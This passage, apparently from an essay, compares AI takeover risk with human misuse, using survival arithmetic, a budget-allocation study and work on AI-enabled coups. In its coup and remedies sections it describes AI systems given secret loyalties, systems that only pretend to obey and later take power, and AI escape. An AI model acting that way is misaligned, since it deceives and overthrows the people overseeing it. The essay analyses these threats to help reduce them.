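The conditional figure is enough for choosing between two misuse projects. If one project cuts c₂ by two points and another cuts it by one, the first is twice as good for both forecasters, because the factor (1 − c₁) multiplies both results. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* compares scenarios in this way. It sets aside takeover by misaligned AI and scores other scenarios on how likely they are, given a baseline scenario, and on how likely each would be to cause an existential catastrophe. It ranks war as the biggest threat, with high severity and moderate plausibility. Stable totalitarianism scores moderate to high on severity but low on plausibility. Martin uses "misuse" for any catastrophe in which human decisions are the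 main cause, so the category includes wars that nobody intended. A pessimist about alignment could accept Martin's ranking and still think everything on it less urgent than takeover.

The unconditional figure also leaves out cost. On the pessimist's estimates, work on misuse could add at most 3 percentage points to the chance of survival, but some of that work might be cheap. If a given budget could take ten points off c₂ or one point off c₁, spending it on misuse would add 1 point to the chance of survival, and spending it on takeover would add 0.7.

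### An experiment on dividing a budget

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, worked out how to divide a fixed budget among several independent risks. Let sᵢ be the current chance of surviving risk i, vᵢ the money spent on it, and aᵢ its "addressability", the amount by which each unit of money raises the chance of surviving it. The aim is to maximise the product:

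(s₁ + a₁v₁) × (s₂ + a₂v₂) × … × (sₙ + aₙvₙ)

The best plan first funds the risk with the lowest ratio sᵢ ÷ aᵢ, a risk that people are unlikely to survive, can easily reduce, or both. Spending raises that ratio. Once it reaches the next-lowest ratio, the plan splits further spending between the two risks so that their ratios stay equal.

In one of their examples, humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another, which makes its overall chance of survival 1.6%. Raising the 4% to 9% increases the overall chance to 3.6%, while raising the 40% to 80% increases it to 3.2%. The five-point gain helps more than the forty-point gain because it multiplies the overall chance by 2.25 instead of 2.

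If the risk is 60% from takeover and 30% from misuse, the chances of surviving them are 40% and 70%. If the whole budget could raise either chance by ten points, all of it should go to takeover under the rule. If it could raise the chance of surviving misuse by twenty points, but still only ten for takeover, three quarters should go to misuse and one quarter to takeover. The first dollar should go to misuse if it would reduce that risk by at least 1.75 times as many points as it would reduce takeover risk (0.7 ÷ 0.4). This threshold is 7 for the pessimist and about 0.74 for the optimist.

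Elga and colleagues then tested whether people divide money in this way. Their participants were 2,072 online volunteers in the United States who had passed an attention check. Each participant played the director of an organisation with $100 million to spend on three risks, and solved six problems from a set of 120.

On average, participants spread the money too evenly. They rightly gave more to risks that were easy to reduce, but they gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. The researchers measured this by fitting a formula with one weight for the chance of survival and another for addressability. In the first experiment, the participants' weight for the chance of survival was 0.97, compared with 3.63 for the best allocations. Their weight for addressability was 2.39, much closer to the ideal 2.98.

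Two other versions of the instructions didn't help. One described each project by how much it would raise the chance of avoiding a disaster. The other also gave the factor by which the whole budget would multiply that chance, and 59% of the people who tried this version failed the attention check.

The researchers suspect that showing projects one at a time is part of the problem. They suggest offering decision makers complete budgets instead, each labelled with its effect on overall risk. For the pessimist, a project that cuts takeover risk by two percentage points would raise overall survival from 7% to 8.4%. A project that cuts misuse risk by three points sounds better but would raise survival only to 7.3%.

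This bias would lead people who accept the pessimist's numbers to spend too much on misuse, since takeover is the risk they are least likely to survive. It is less clear whether the bias affects real policy. Elga and colleagues tested members of the public and recommend repeating the study with policymakers. They also admit that real projects usually have diminishing returns, while every dollar spent on the projects in their study produced the same gain.

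### When the gains simply add up

Vasco Grilo, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the multiplication hardly matters at realistic levels of risk. In an example from the study, the three disasters had probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%, which leaves a 0.08% chance of surviving them all. Grilo thinks the chance of avoiding near-term extinction is close to 100%.

His argument uses two risks, r₁ and r₂, and cuts them by d₁ and d₂. The chance of survival then rises by:

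(1 − r₂)d₁ + (1 − r₁)d₂ + d₁d₂

If neither risk is above 10%, both brackets are at least 0.9. The last term is tiny when the cuts are small, so the total gain is roughly d₁ + d₂. Ignoring diminishing returns, the best plan is to spend everything on whichever risk falls by the most percentage points per dollar.

Elga agreed that the difference is modest at such levels but noted that it doesn't vanish. If the chances of surviving two risks are 90% and 99%, a small increase in the first raises the overall chance of survival 10% more than the same increase in the second.

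The table gives the gain from taking one point off both takeover and misuse.

| Takeover | Misuse | Gain if the cuts simply add | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2 points | 1.8 points |
| 60% | 30% | 2 points | 1.1 points |
| 90% | 30% | 2 points | 0.8 points |

Grilo's shortcut is fine for anyone who shares his low estimates, and it would cause little error for someone using Ord's table. It can't be used to correct the pessimist, because it relies on the probability of takeover being 10% or less, which the pessimist disputes.

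### Seizing power with AI

The best-developed case for prioritizing a form of misuse concerns coups. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways advanced AI could help a few people seize a state. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into systems that the army later deploys. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to plan strategy, design weapons and break into computer networks.

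Even dictators have always needed other people to fight, govern and work for them, and those people could refuse. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could remove this check.

An AI-enabled coup could happen whether or not alignment succeeds. If it succeeds, a few people could align powerful systems to themselves instead of to society. If it fails without anyone noticing, plotters might attempt a coup with systems that only pretend to obey, and rule until the systems took power for themselves. Plotters are less likely to rely on a system that is obviously misaligned. Work against coups therefore has some value even if alignment fails, because it could prevent an AI takeover that would have begun with a coup.

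The harm also has to be permanent to count as an existential catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that concentrated power is not enough to show that catastrophe or permanent disempowerment would follow. One would also have to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available ways of correcting it fail. Davidson and colleagues partly address this by arguing that AI systems could preserve a ruler's goals indefinitely, and that a coup in the country that leads in AI might give the coup's leaders control of the rest of the world. But they concede that if the plotters hold only one state, other states could prevent their rule from becoming permanent. If half of successful coups became permanent and worldwide, a 30% chance of a successful coup would mean a 15% chance of existential catastrophe.

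Whether coups deserve as much attention as AI takeover depends on the estimated chance of takeover. Tom Davidson's rough estimates for the two are about equal. If takeover has a 10% chance and a permanent coup has a 10% chance given no takeover, cutting either probability by one percentage point raises the chance of avoiding both by 0.9 points, so the one that takes less effort to reduce should come first. Davidson and colleagues believe countermeasures could reduce the risk of extreme harm from coups to very low levels if work begins now.

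### Value conditional on survival

These calculations all treat every catastrophe as equally bad. In the Forethought essay *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson leans towards the view that a takeover by people would be worse. Davidson expects future AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would, because developers can monitor training closely and reward good behaviour, while evolution often rewarded selfishness.

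Neither an AI nor a person who has seized power is typical, so Davidson compares the two on the condition that a takeover has happened. An AI takeover suggests that alignment has failed, at least the part meant to make the system cooperative. A human takeover suggests that the person is unusually ruthless, and Davidson thinks AI is less likely than people to be sadistic or vengeful. But he also thinks, like Scott Alexander, that a secure ruler has less to gain from cruelty, and he adds that future AI systems may get most of their training from automated tasks that reward success instead of kindness.

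Others think that a human takeover would be much less bad, since people would survive and share most ordinary human values. A forecaster who accepts either view should weight each probability by the value lost. If an AI takeover loses all of the future's value and a human takeover loses a tenth of it, a 12% chance of human takeover has the same expected loss as a 1.2% chance of AI takeover.

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, uses a similar calculation to argue for work on improving futures that avoid catastrophe. He writes the value of the future as the product of two quantities. "Surviving" is the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. "Flourishing" is the expected value of the future if we avoid that loss, as a percentage of the best feasible future. Flourishing is conditional on survival, like the 30% for misuse, but it measures value instead of probability.

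MacAskill thinks that the chance of survival is above 80% and that flourishing, the value of the future if we survive, is below 10% of the best feasible future. With exactly 80% and 10%, eliminating every catastrophe would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the best feasible future's value. Raising flourishing to 100% would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising flourishing by one percentage point would add 8 times as much value as raising the chance of survival by one point.

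The pessimist wouldn't get this result. If the chance of surviving is 10% and the chance of flourishing if we survive is also 10%, completely solving either problem adds 9 percentage points to the chance of both. MacAskill's comparison depends on a fairly low estimate of takeover risk, as does the optimist's concern about misuse. He also thinks flourishing is probably harder to improve, so he concludes only that the two kinds of work are roughly comparable.

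Concentrated power can reduce either survival or flourishing. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* defines failing to survive as anything that, in the near term, locks humanity into a future of almost no value. A dictatorship could be that bad, but one that kept half of the future's value would reduce flourishing instead. MacAskill lists preventing human concentration of power among the promising ways to improve flourishing. A forecaster who counts only existential catastrophes would leave the milder dictatorship out of the misuse figure, even though half of the future's value would be lost.

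MacAskill adds that a world which narrowly avoids a catastrophe is likely to be badly coordinated or vulnerable in other ways, so its future will probably be worse than average. In his example, if such futures reached only 5% of the best feasible value, eliminating every catastrophe would add 1% instead of 2%.

### Whether a human takeover prevents an AI takeover

If a human takeover is much less bad than an AI takeover and also prevents one, stopping coups could make things worse. Suppose coups come first and succeed in 30 of 100 futures, and AI would take over in 60% of those 30 if the coups failed. If a successful coup preserves 90% of the future's value and an AI takeover destroys all of it, those 30 futures would keep 90% of their value with the coups but only 40% on average without them. Preventing the coups would then lose the equivalent of 15 good futures. On these assumptions about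 value, a coup is the better outcome whenever the risk of AI takeover without it is above 10%.

That result depends on which futures have successful coups. A coup might lower the later risk of AI takeover by ending the race between companies inside one country. It would also be evidence that alignment was going well, because AI systems strong enough to take over a state would have handed power to the person giving the orders. But if alignment was going that well, AI takeover was probably unlikely in those futures anyway, and the coup would mostly displace good outcomes.

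Failed coup attempts could also raise the total risk of AI takeover, even if successful coups happen mostly in futures where alignment went well. People who attempt a coup have to trust their AI systems with enormous power, and they can't easily ask other people to supervise the systems, since most people would oppose the plan. If the systems are misaligned, the attempt gives them an excellent opportunity to take over.

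A successful coup may also be only weak evidence about whether AI systems are aligned. A human ruler might be useful to a misaligned system for some time, for instance in dealing with other countries. The international race could continue unless one country had a large lead. And coups might succeed mostly in futures with weak information security and alignment audits. Those safeguards also protect against AI takeover, so takeover would be more likely than average in those futures.

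| Chance of AI takeover if the 30 coups are prevented | Gain if a coup is as bad as AI takeover | Gain if a coup is a tenth as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28.5 futures | 1.5 futures |
| 60% | 12 futures | −15 futures |
| 80% | 6 futures | −21 futures |

The first row fits the view that coups displace good outcomes, and the last fits the view that they happen in careless worlds. The table assumes that a successful coup rules out any later AI takeover, which favours coups. If AI systems are bound to replace the ruler eventually, the future is another mixed case, and its label doesn't affect how much good preventing the coup would do.

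Even if records of outcomes existed, they couldn't settle the dispute, because they wouldn't show what would have happened without the coups. Anyone who puts a number on the coups' benefit or harm has to rely on an argument about which futures include coups.

### Shared causes and shared remedies

Takeover and misuse may also share causes. Grey and Segerie describe "risk amplifiers" that make every category of AI risk more likely and more severe. Suppose half of the 100 futures are careless, with AI companies racing each other, and half are careful.

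| | Futures | Takeover | Misuse | No catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 50 | 40 | 5 | 5 |
| Careful | 50 | 20 | 7 | 23 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 12 | 28 |

The totals are the same as before, but misuse ends half of the careless futures that escape takeover and only 23% of the careful ones. Removing takeover would now save about 35 futures instead of 42, because most of the rescued futures are careless and face a high risk of misuse. Making every future careful would save 18, which is more than the 12 from eliminating misuse. A list of risks by pathway has no row for carelessness, so readers who looked only for the largest row would miss this option.

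Some remedies also work against both dangers. Davidson and colleagues recommend checking for secret loyalties in models, their training data and the code used to train them. An audit that can find a hidden loyalty to a chief executive might also find a goal that nobody intended. Good information security would make it harder for an insider to tamper with a system, and probably harder for the system to escape. They also recommend that developers share information about what their systems can do, which would give outsiders more warning of either danger.

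Other remedies reduce one risk but increase the other. *Misalignment or misuse?* argues that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, but that alignment techniques that don't increase it are possible in principle. To limit misuse, the paper recommends making systems robust, using AI control methods, and above all good governance.

The two forecasters could reasonably disagree about a technique that lowers takeover risk by five percentage points and raises misuse risk by the same amount, but both should welcome an audit programme that cuts each risk by a tenth.

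| Change in overall survival | Pessimist | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover down 5 points, misuse up 5 points | +2.8 points | −1.5 points |
| Both risks down by a tenth | +6.9 points | +3.2 points |

MIRI's preferred remedy, an international halt to the development of superintelligence, would prevent both a takeover by a superintelligence and a coup carried out with one. It would not prevent the misuse of weaker systems. MIRI would also require developers to do advanced AI work in a limited number of monitored places, under a chain of command that could shut it down. Such powers are dangerous too. In one of Martin's scenarios, surveillance that is necessary to stop rogue actors from using dangerous AI gradually expands until it supports a totalitarian state.

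Centralising AI development in a single project poses a similar choice. Davidson and colleagues advise against it unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, because it would make a coup easier. If centralising cut the probability of takeover by five percentage points, the pessimist should accept it as long as the probability of misuse given no takeover stayed below about 53%, but the optimist should reject it if that probability rose from 30% to more than 33.5%.
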